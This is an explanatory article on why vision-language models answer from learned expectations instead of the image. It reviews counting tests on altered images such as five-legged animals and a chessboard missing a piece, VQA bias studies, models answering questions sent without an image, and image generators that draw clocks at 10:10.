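# When multimodal AI models answer from learned expectations instead of the image

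## What it means to answer from a prior

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When a VLM is shown a chessboard set up for a new game but with one piece missing, and is asked how many pieces are on the board, it will often answer 32 instead of 31. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put this question to five leading models of 2025, including Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. On one such board, all five answered 32. The researchers drew their boards with a script that removed or replaced exactly one piece of the starting position. Every square was in plain view, and the question gave no hint that anything was unusual. The same five models got every count right on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects.

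Nearly every published picture of a chess starting position shows 32 pieces, so a model can learn to expect 32. An expectation like this, learned from regularities in training data, is a prior. The prior answer is what is usually true of the subject (32 pieces, four legs on a dog), and the grounded answer is what the given image supports. Priors also cover colours, shapes, common poses and common layouts, but counts are the clearest examples because a count is either right or wrong.

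### How a VLM is built and trained

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, each describing a patch of it. A small network, the projection, converts those vectors into a format the language model can take as input. The language model receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, along with the words of the question, and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their projection has two layers and merges each two-by-two block of the encoder's output into a single visual token. Some recent models drop the separate encoder and feed patches of pixels almost directly to the language model.

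A VLM is usually built from an encoder and a language model that are already trained. The language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, much of which describes how things look. Vo and colleagues point out that a language model can learn from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 13 stripes, so a VLM may have its priors before it processes any images.

For Qwen3-VL, the developers first trained only the projection, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material. They then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens of plain text and text with images. Next, they fine-tuned the model on example answers, trained it to imitate a stronger model using only text, and finally applied reinforcement learning. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler two-stage recipe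 in which both stages train the model to make the correct output text as probable as possible, an objective that rewards correct text regardless of how the model arrives at it.

### Two routes to the same number

A model can reach a number by recognising the subject and recalling what is usual for it, or by finding the parts in the image and counting them. Vo and colleagues put the first route into words: "I am seeing a chicken, so there must be two legs". Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, treat a model's answer as a mixture of such routes:

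P(answer | image, question) = Σ P(answer | image, question, route) × P(route | image, question)

A model's answer depends on a weighted sum over the available routes, such as counting and recall. A model that can count may still answer from recall if recall has most of the weight for that image and question.

On an ordinary picture of a two-legged peacock, counting the legs and relying on the prior both give the answer two. A high score on such pictures therefore doesn't show whether a model always counts, sometimes counts, or never does. This problem is common in experiments on vision models. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) note in *Ill-Posed by Design* that when several cues support the same answer, removing one may leave the answer unchanged, and the experimenter cannot tell whether the model ignored that cue or fell back on the others.

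Altering the picture makes recall and counting give different answers. If the peacock has three legs, recall gives two and counting gives three. Researchers call the altered picture a counterfactual image and the unaltered one a factual image. The comparison is informative only if the edit changes little besides the feature being asked about and leaves the subject recognisable. Small numbers also help. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses small counts for most of its images because VLMs count less accurately as the number of objects grows, even where no usual number exists. The chessboard is therefore a poorer test than a dog with five legs, since a model could miss 31 just by miscounting.

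### Bayes' rule and the missing piece

The two routes can also combine. A model may detect some evidence of a gap on the board and still answer 32 if its expectation outweighs that evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence needed to overcome the expectation.

Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe vision in general as inference of this kind. The viewer wants to know the state of the world and has only an image. The prior probability is how likely each state was before the image arrived, and the likelihood is how probable this image would be if that state were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each state given the image. For two rival answers the rule is simplest in odds:

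P(32 | image) / P(31 | image) = [P(32) / P(31)] × [P(image | 32) / P(image | 31)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of 32 pieces and the visual evidence favours 31 by 50 to 1. Dividing 1,000 by 50 gives odds of 20 to 1 for 32, a probability of about 95%. The model would confidently give the wrong answer, even though the evidence it extracted was fairly strong and favoured the correct one. The evidence would have to favour 31 by more than 1,000 to 1 to reverse the answer.

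| Prior odds for 32 | Visual evidence for 31 | Resulting odds | Probability of answering 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 20 to 1 for 32 | 95% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2,500 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for 31 | 29% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 20,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 for 31 | 5% |
| 1 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 for 31 | 2% |

The second row shows the result of two independent looks at the board, each providing evidence of 50 to 1. The last row keeps the original evidence but changes the prior to match a test in which half the boards are missing a piece. Seen this way, the answer 32 is a reasonable result of a prior that suits ordinary boards but is badly wrong for a test made of altered ones.

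Whether VLMs actually combine evidence like this is an empirical question, and the best support so far comes from a neighbouring problem. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers, for example a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. They blurred the image and garbled the passage by degrees. In logarithms Bayes' rule turns into a sum, so their formula adds the model's initial leaning between the two answers to the evidence from the text and the evidence from the image, with a fitted weight on each kind of evidence:

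log-odds of the answer = prior log-odds + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The researchers fitted the weights on cases with at most one source degraded, then predicted the models' preferences on new examples with both degraded. The predictions fit well for three models (R² between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect) and less well for Gemma 3 (0.69). An alternative rule, in which the model follows whichever source it is more confident about, did clearly worse. As the image got blurrier, the answers shifted gradually towards the text.

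A model can also answer wrongly because it gives visual evidence too little weight. In the third row of the table, the evidence favors 31 by 20,000 to 1. If the model gives that evidence half its proper weight, the logarithm of the odds is halved, which reduces the odds to their square root, about 141 to 1. The prior is then stronger than the evidence, and the model favors 32 by about 7 to 1. A very strong prior or a poor view of the board can also produce 32, so a single wrong answer isn't enough to identify the cause.

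Barua and colleagues do not claim that VLMs reason optimally, and they varied the evidence without separately varying what the models had learned in training. Related experiments have a similar gap. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a scene contained a given object after the prompt asserted, with increasing certainty, that it did not. In a pilot with two older models, stronger assertions overturned many correct answers, while cropping the image to the object corrected many wrong ones. The "prior" in that test was the user's assertion, not something learned in training. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) had nine models estimate lengths and distances over a series of trials. The more capable models often relied more on expectation when the image was noisy, as a Bayesian observer would, but those expectations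 came from earlier trials in the same session. These studies make the Bayesian account of the chessboard plausible but do not test it.

### Why training leaves the habit in place

During training, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. Suppose that one starting board in 1,000 in the training data lacks a piece, and that the captions state the number correctly. A model that gives equal probability to every number from 1 to 32 has an average loss of about 3.47. A model that never examines the pieces, and always gives 32 a probability of 99.9% and 31 the remainder, has an average loss of about 0.008. Its loss is high on the boards with 31 pieces, but they are too rare to raise the average much. Learning to count the pieces on these boards could therefore reduce the average loss by at most another 0.008, less than a quarter of one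 percent of the original 3.47.

Counting helps a model answer questions about pictures of apples or parked cars, which have no usual number. A model can therefore learn to count even if its training rarely required it to count on chessboards.

Real training sets contain a lot of material that a model can predict from recall. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, Lee and Hwang (2026) measured how much the image helps a partly trained model, LLaVA-1.5, predict each word of its own training answers. They compared the loss with the real image to the loss with a blurred one. The real image cut the loss by 3.59 for the word "white" and by 0.03 for "a". Some whole questions could be answered from common sense. Standard training gives all these words and examples equal weight, and Lee and Hwang argue that it therefore doesn't push models to separate what requires the image from what they can guess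 from the text.

A model can get steadily better at its training objective while learning rather little from images. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models without a separate encoder and tested them throughout training by replacing the image with a uniform grey one. On images of documents, the loss fell by 0.83 over most of the training run, yet replacing the image never raised it by more than 0.11. Nearly all the improvement was in predicting language. At the end of training, the real image lowered the loss by only 3% on screenshots and by up to 46% on charts. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for commercial systems, because the models had at most about a billion parameters and the image mattered far more when a pretrained encoder was added.

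Developers try to counter this to some extent. The Qwen Team included a set of counting examples and discarded any image-based mathematics problem that a model could solve without the image. But a counting example favours counting over recall only if the correct number differs from the usual one.

### When a prior helps and when it harms

Priors are not in themselves a defect. If a picture shows a dog in long grass with three legs visible, the dog could have three legs, or four with one hidden. The visual evidence barely distinguishes the two, so the answer comes from the prior, and four is almost always right. Yuille and Kersten make the same point with a drawing of a circle, which could be the outline of several solids. People see a sphere because spheres are common and look round from every side.

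Meivar and colleagues studied a task where the image can never settle the matter. The real size of an object cannot be worked out from a single photograph without some known reference for scale. They asked 12 open VLMs for the dimensions of objects in everyday scenes and gave the same questions, without the photographs, to ChatGPT 5.5. The text-only model came within 10% of the true size on 36.9% of questions, against 30.8% for the best of the VLMs and 39.3% for a person looking at the photographs. Knowing how big microwaves tend to be was worth more than anything the VLMs got from the pixels. (On a second set, with nine common kinds of object, two of the three largest VLMs did beat it.)

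A prior does harm when the image settles the question but the model still answers from the prior. A flat diagram of a chessboard, for example, settles whether a square is empty, because no piece can be hidden. Intermediate cases are common, though, and they may explain a pattern that Alzahrani and colleagues found. When they removed a part from a familiar subject, models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when they added a part. A missing leg could in principle be hidden, but that can't explain an extra leg. The edited areas in their images were fully visible, so the usual number was still wrong, but the ordinary photographs used to train models include many legs that are merely out of view. The wording of the question also matters, because "How many legs does this animal have?" and "How many legs are visible?" have different correct answers for the dog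 in the grass.

How harmful the error is depends on the use. In a medical scan or a factory inspection, the user is generally looking for the unusual case.

### Accuracy, bias rate and other errors

An answer about a counterfactual image can match the grounded answer, the prior answer, or neither. Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the grounded answer, and the bias rate is the share of all answers that match the prior answer. The rest are other errors. The five models Vo and colleagues tested averaged 17.05% correct answers, 75.70% prior answers and 7.25% other errors.

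Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is answering from a prior or counting badly. Two models might each get half the five-legged dogs right, but one answers "four" for nearly all the rest, while the other gives wrong answers spread across three, six and seven. The first is probably relying on what it knows about dogs, and the second is bad at counting. A fix for one problem may not help with the other. The rate of prior answers also depends on whether it is measured over all answers or only the wrong ones. In Vo and colleagues' test, prior answers made up 75.70% of all answers but about 91% of the wrong ones.

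The bias rate is still an imperfect measure. Most edits change a count by one, so a model that tries to count 31 pieces can arrive at 32 by accident. Far more answers of 32 than of 30 indicate that the model is relying on the prior. On yes-or-no questions, the bias rate can't separate errors caused by the prior from other errors, because the only possible wrong answer is also the prior answer.

Fixing one prior answer in advance for all models also assumes that they share the same expectations. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, compared six models and found that they agreed on the prior answer less than 80% of the time. They also found that models could answer over 15% of the items in existing tests correctly without the image, sometimes by luck and sometimes because the supposedly odd answer was the one the model expected. They instead ask each model the question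 first without the image, discard the items it gets right, and count how often it repeats its first answer when shown the image. A fixed answer is probably safe enough for chessboards and dogs, but it is less reliable for subjects such as customs or social behaviour, where what counts as usual is less clear.

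## Evidence from training data, unseen images and image generators

The simplest way to identify a model's learned expectations is to ask it a question about an image without providing the image. Any correct answers must come from the wording of the question or from something the model learned in training. Researchers were doing this by 2016, with models far smaller than today's.

### Early visual question answering

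Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, released a dataset of about 760,000 open-ended questions on 250,000 images, which became a standard test. The people who wrote the questions could see the images, and this gave away many of the answers, because people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the whole dataset. The best model they tested, the winner of that year's competition, scored 60.4% with the images.

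To discourage models from answering without using the image, the dataset VQA v2 pairs most questions with two images that have different answers. For each question, a paid worker saw the 24 images most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. A model that never uses the image gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

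For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image. For example, they couldn't find a banana that wasn't yellow for the question "What color is the banana?" Ordinary photographs are therefore least useful for testing the strongest priors, which is a good reason to alter or generate images.

Goyal and colleagues tested models trained on the old dataset against the new one. The question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and the competition winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The winner lost almost as many points as the question-only model, so a good part of its earlier score probably came from guessing from the question. Some of the loss may also have occurred because less common answers, such as higher counts, can be harder to see. Retraining the winner on the same amount of balanced data raised its score to 56.1%, and using twice as much raised it to 59.1%.

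Balancing weakened the priors but left them the same in training and test, so a model still benefited from learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the priors differ between the two. They grouped questions that shared both an opening and an answer, such as "What color is the" with the answer "white", and put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The kind of images stayed the same, and about 96% of the test answers still occurred somewhere in training. Every model they tried did poorly on the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors").

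| Model | All questions: VQA v2 | All questions: VQA-CP v2 | Number questions: VQA v2 | Number questions: VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question's opening | 32.1% | 8.8% | 27.0% | 11.7% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% | 31.0% | 11.6% |
| SAN, a widely used model | 52.0% | 25.0% | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| MCB, the 2016 competition winner | 59.7% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 12.0% |

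Two of the models used the image, but they had hardly learned to count: on VQA-CP questions with a number for an answer, those two did no better than the two that didn't use it.

VQA-CP is a severe test, though. If no training question that begins "What color is the" has the answer "black", the model in effect learns that "black" is never right there. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds against the correct answer are enormous, and even a model that detects the colour well may not overcome them. The drop shows that models use the answer statistics of their training set, but it understates how well they detect what is in the image.

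The models of that time were small networks that learned from one dataset and mostly chose their answers from a list of the one to three thousand most common. Nobody can re-sort the training data of a commercial VLM in the same way. Researchers still use training methods meant to weaken priors, and they still test models where the usual answer is wrong. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) trace the test in *Seeing What Is Actually There* back to VQA-CP. On their test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones.

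### Modern models without the image

Newer tests also contain questions that models can answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested text-only language models on the questions from six popular tests for vision-language models. Some questions contained their own answer ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?") and others needed only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?"). On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Google's GeminiPro scored 42.9% without images, compared with 22.1% for random choice. The version of GeminiPro with vision scored 44.4% with the images. The problem varied widely between tests. On MMBench, GeminiPro scored 18.4% without images, and the version with vision scored 68.1% with them.

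The study also found that some VLMs, when given no images, scored much higher than the language models they were built on. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, compared with 25.7% for its language model. The researchers attribute the gap to test questions that had leaked into the data used for training on images. That is plausible, but this kind of training can also teach a model the subject matter or format of such tests. To build a cleaner test, MMStar, the researchers dropped every question that more than two of eight language models could answer, and people then picked 1,500 of the rest.

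In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough work of this kind, testing leading models of late 2025. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without an image or any mention that one was missing. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if the model neither noted the missing image nor expressed doubt. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Gemini-3-Pro gave the text of a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to name a celestial object, three models described Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than through the programming interfaces used in these tests, unless the prompt said it had an attachment.

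Mirages also show that the usual answer in the training data may not be the usual one in the world. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease far more often, and melanoma and heart attack came up frequently. Most moles are harmless, but a mole probably seldom appears in print next to a request for a diagnosis unless something is wrong with it, which would explain the melanoma answers.

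The researchers then ran four models on six standard tests with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. However, this ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would keep about 71% of its accuracy.

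The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three of the tests allow a closer look.

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
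| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% of its accuracy on these tests, but Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47% to 55%. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and test, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. In these counts, that is not true of Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA, possibly because the two experiments used different settings. Both models still did far better than chance on text alone and gained a lot from the images.

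The last column comes from B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of each test. Many of those questions may have been sound, because if three models guessed at random on questions with five options, at least one of them would be right about 49% of the time. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Perhaps the wording of the remaining questions points to a wrong answer and the model follows it even when it has the image. But the cleaning also leaves behind the hardest questions and any with a mistake in the answer key, which could also explain the low score.

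Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, the notice lowered accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in five. They infer that a model draws on some patterns only when it answers as though it had an image. A simpler possibility is that the notice makes the model more cautious. In either case, researchers who ask for guesses will underestimate how much a model can answer from text alone.

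To find out how well a model can do on a test from its text alone, a small text-only model with three billion parameters was trained on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same source, it beat every leading VLM in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The regularities in that test must therefore be strong enough to produce a high score without the images. The experiment doesn't show that the leading VLMs had learned them.

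### What text teaches about appearances

A model can answer from text only if it has learned from text what things look like. BERT, which was trained on text alone, provided early evidence that language models do learn this. *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (2020) reported that BERT's internal representation of a word in context could be used to find the matching image within five tries 36% of the time.

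In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked text-only models, including GPT-4, to write programs that draw pictures. The models drew recognisable objects and whole scenes, such as a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake. They did badly on textures, precise shapes and points of contact between objects, and all of them had trouble drawing digits.

The researchers then reversed the task. People drew pictures in an interface that recorded each drawing as code, and the models chose a label for the code from a list. GPT-4 was right 23% of the time for objects and 21% for scenes, where chance was 20%. (GPT-3.5 scored 38% on scenes.) So these models could produce a typical example but mostly could not recognise a particular one drawn by someone else. Reading a drawing from code is a strange task, and a VLM has a vision encoder to help it. Still, a VLM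 built on this kind of language model starts with a good knowledge of what is typical and little practice with individual cases.

### How often the data mention a fact

If priors come from training data, they should match the data even where the data misrepresent the world. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) tested this for colour. It compared people's answers about the colours of 521 common objects with the colours mentioned in text and those given by language models. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched the real colours. Text differs from reality because writers tend to leave out the obvious, which is known as reporting bias. For instance, "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Models also trained on images came closer to the real colours.

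Captions are less help for numbers. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of several open models for words that suggest counting, then checked samples by hand. In LAION-2B, a collection of roughly two billion captioned images from the web, 8.8% of the captions contained such a word, but they estimate that only 1.7% gave a count of something visible. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2%. The share was 6.0% in the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and 16.8% in that of Molmo, another open VLM.

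They explain that people mention only what is worth saying. "Six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats" and seldom tells the reader anything more useful. The usual number must be even less worth mentioning, since hardly anyone would caption a photograph "a dog with four legs". Such captions give a model few chances to learn that it must get a number from the image. More data of the same kind doesn't change this, and in their tests, increasing the size of models and datasets did not by default teach the models to count. Asking for the information did help. Instructions like those used to create the LLaVA and Molmo data produced two to three times as many mentions of counts and positions as the instructions for COCO, an older collection, even for the same images.

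None of these studies tests the link directly by counting how often a body of text states each fact and then checking whether VLMs are more likely to answer from the facts it states most often. Paik and colleagues come closest, but they study language models, and only colours. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, measure the strength of each prior by asking a model the question several times in different words, without an image, and taking the share of answers that match the usual value. They treat a fact as entrenched when that share reaches 80%. They call the share a frequency, but it measures how often the model gives the usual answer, not how often its training data states the fact.

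There is better evidence that the strength of a prior affects the answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) presents ten cases in which the text is reworded without changing its meaning and the image stays the same. In one of them, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her. Based on the text alone, "nose" had a 99.8% probability of being the next word, and the model answered "nose". A rewording cut that probability to 14.8%, and the answer changed to "face". The cases are hand-picked, so they show that a text prior can determine an answer but not how often it does. Vo and colleagues found a smaller effect across their whole test. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered images lowered accuracy by another two to six points.

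### Image generators that return to the typical

Image generators do the reverse of VLMs, producing images from text. They also learn from captioned pictures, so they should tend to draw the usual thing even when the prompt asks for something else. Clocks are a good test because the position of the hands is either right or wrong. Watch advertisements have shown the hands at ten past ten for decades.

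Older image generators almost never draw a clock showing the requested time. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux.1. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within six degrees of the correct position, which is one minute for the minute hand. Many of the clocks showed 10:10. When asked for a given fraction of a pizza or another round object, the generators often drew the whole object or an ordinary slice.

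*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) reports a broader test, run in October 2026, of 52 generators, 20 of them current. Each image was supposed to show three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the images, and all three still showed 10:10 in 21%. Describing the position of each hand in words worked no better (30%). Attaching a simple drawing of the three dials raised the share of images with all three clocks right to 75%.

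| Generator | Clocks at 10:10 when no time is requested | Images fully right, time in digits | Images fully right, with drawn dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The problem is no longer universal, since two OpenAI models drew every requested time and a few others came close. A model can also have a strong default and still follow the prompt, as Nano Banana 2.1 did. MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 whatever time the prompt gave, but it drew all the times correctly once it had a picture to follow, so it was able to draw the hands in other positions. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10, yet it got no image fully right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Its errors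 must come mainly from something other than this default, just as a VLM can miscount without giving the answer it learned to expect.

In a pilot run, some generators printed the requested time on the dial, for example in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10. Cazzaniga suggests that such models register the request but connect it only weakly to the position of the hands, for which they have a strong prior. The drawn dials don't prove this, because they also made some of the clocks plainer and perhaps easier to draw. Güzelant and colleagues got a similar improvement by retraining an old version of Stable Diffusion to take the angles of the hands as numbers instead of words, which raised accuracy to between 63% and 78%.

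Image generators also have trouble with counts, which affects other tests in the field because many use generated images. When Wang and colleagues generated counterfactual images, they accepted only 36.4% of those meant to show an unusual number, compared with 88.9% for an unusual colour and 90.2% for an unusual shape. They note that this pattern would be expected if generators were biased towards familiar images, though they also rejected images for being ambiguous or of poor quality.

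### Closed data and correct guesses

Most of the evidence about training data comes from open collections such as LAION. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so for GPT or Gemini, the link between data and priors is inferred from how the models behave. That inference is reasonable for dogs having four legs, since any large collection of text and pictures will contain that pattern. But even for clocks, Cazzaniga presents advertising photographs as a plausible, not established, origin of the default.

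A correct answer without the image also doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. If a model scores 60% without images and 80% with them, the images must have changed its answer on at least 20% of the questions. On the 60% it got right without images, the model may have guessed again when it had the image, or it may have read every answer off the image. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

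Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether "mirage-like" answers could be identified from the internal vectors of two open VLMs while the image was present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it declined to answer without it. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the vectors, using pairs of answers to reworded versions of the same question about the same image. It was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, where chance is 50%. The researchers suspect that some mirages come from answering from the text alone and others from forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They have not tested this by intervening in the models, and their label is only a proxy for what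 they want to measure. For example, a model that says "four legs" with and without a photograph of an ordinary dog would count as mirage-like even if it had counted the legs in the photograph.

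## Counting tests on altered images of familiar things

Asking a question without an image shows what a model expects, but not whether it still answers from that expectation when an image contradicts it. Two studies test this for counts on a large scale. Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of 2025 on VLMBias, a set of slightly altered images of seven kinds of subject. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them newer, on CounterCount, which covers 379 subjects and pairs every altered image with an unaltered one.

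### The images and questions in VLMBias

VLMBias contains 464 different pictures, each at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. To make the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues used Gemini-2.0 Flash, a Google model that can draw and edit images. It drew side views of well-known mammals and birds, then added one leg in the middle of the body. They made four attempts per animal, checked the results by hand, and kept one clear picture each of 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds.

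The altered logos are Adidas with four stripes, Nike with two swooshes, Audi with five rings, Mercedes with a four-pointed star and Maserati with a five-pronged trident. In early trials, some models correctly counted four stripes on an Adidas logo against a plain white background, so the researchers made the task harder by putting the logos where they normally appear, on cars and athletes' shoes. The 69 resulting pictures test only five changes.

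The other pictures were drawn with code rather than an image generator. For 20 national flags, a language model edited the drawing code to add or remove one star or stripe, and the researchers corrected three flags by hand. Scripts drew the chess pieces, the game boards with an extra or missing row or column, the optical illusions and a set of patterned grids.

The wording of the questions gives no hint of the usual answer. The researchers asked models "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", and they called the Nike swoosh a "stylized curve". Several earlier tests had named the odd feature in a yes-or-no question, such as whether a car had square wheels, so the wording itself could have misled the model. When Vo and colleagues named the subject in the question ("the left Nike shoe" instead of "the left shoe"), the average accuracy of two models fell from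 18.4% to 13.7%. On chess pieces, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44% to 16%.

The researchers tested the five models on 66 unaltered pictures to confirm that they knew the usual numbers, and all five had perfect scores. For the illusions, they checked only whether a model could name the figure and give its well-known answer. They left the patterned grids out of the check. They had invented these grids, which have no usual answer outside the test.

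### Results by subject

The table gives the average of the five models on the two counting questions. For the illusions, the questions were yes-or-no.

| Subject | Different pictures | Correct | Prior answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91 | 2.12% | 94.14% | 3.74% |
| Logos | 69 | 6.13% | 92.99% | 0.88% |
| Flags | 40 | 9.25% | 88.92% | 1.83% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 48 | 26.25% | 67.92% | 5.83% |
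| Rows and columns of game boards | 28 | 2.26% | 93.45% | 4.29% |
| Optical illusions | 132 | 50.87% | 49.05% | 0.08% |
| Patterned grids | 56 | 22.44% | 43.45% | 34.11% |
| Average of the seven | | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |

The animals give the clearest result, because the counts are small and everyone knows the usual number. Each model answered 546 questions, covering 91 pictures at three sizes with two wordings. Gemini-2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the usual number every time. o4-mini was right once, o3 five times and GPT-4.1 52 times. GPT-4.1 also gave some other wrong number in about 11% of its answers, such as six legs for a five-legged elephant, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky miscounts. People counted the legs correctly 94% of the time after looking at a picture for two seconds.

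Vo and colleagues also showed the models the original and the altered animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, so the models only had to notice a difference, not state a number. The correct answer was always no, but the models gave it only 12% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These errors are stable. The researchers ran the whole test five times with o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7, and accuracy varied by less than a percentage point. In about 73% of cases, none of the five attempts was correct. Tripling the width and height of the images raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%.

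Some of the other low scores have more than one possible cause. The models were right 0.44% of the time on car badges, compared with 17.57% on shoes, probably because a badge takes up very little of a picture of a whole car. They did better on stars in flags (11.79%) than on stripes (4.52%), which touch each other and are harder to tell apart. No model correctly counted the rows or columns of any altered Sudoku or Go board. A Go board has 19 lines each way, so a model might miscount them even without a learned expectation. But 93% of the answers about game boards gave the standard size, which is too many for miscounting alone to explain. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly counted the rows and columns of plain grids 74% of the time.

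The researchers also asked directly whether the picture showed the normal version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the unaltered pictures and 25% of the altered ones. This is weaker evidence than the counts. One question asked whether the logos on a pair of shoes were Adidas logos. The correct answer was "no", but a person could reasonably call a four-striped version an Adidas logo with a mistake in it.

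### Chess pieces

For the chess pictures, a script picked 12 occupied squares on the starting board of western chess and 12 on that of xiangqi (Chinese chess). It made two versions for each square, one with the piece removed and one with it replaced by a different piece of the same colour. That gives 48 boards, or 144 images at three sizes. Models were asked to count all the pieces if one was missing, or the pieces of the new type if one had been replaced, for instance 17 pawns instead of 16, or three generals instead of two in xiangqi. Some of the replacements therefore need only a small count, which makes errors in the counting itself less likely.

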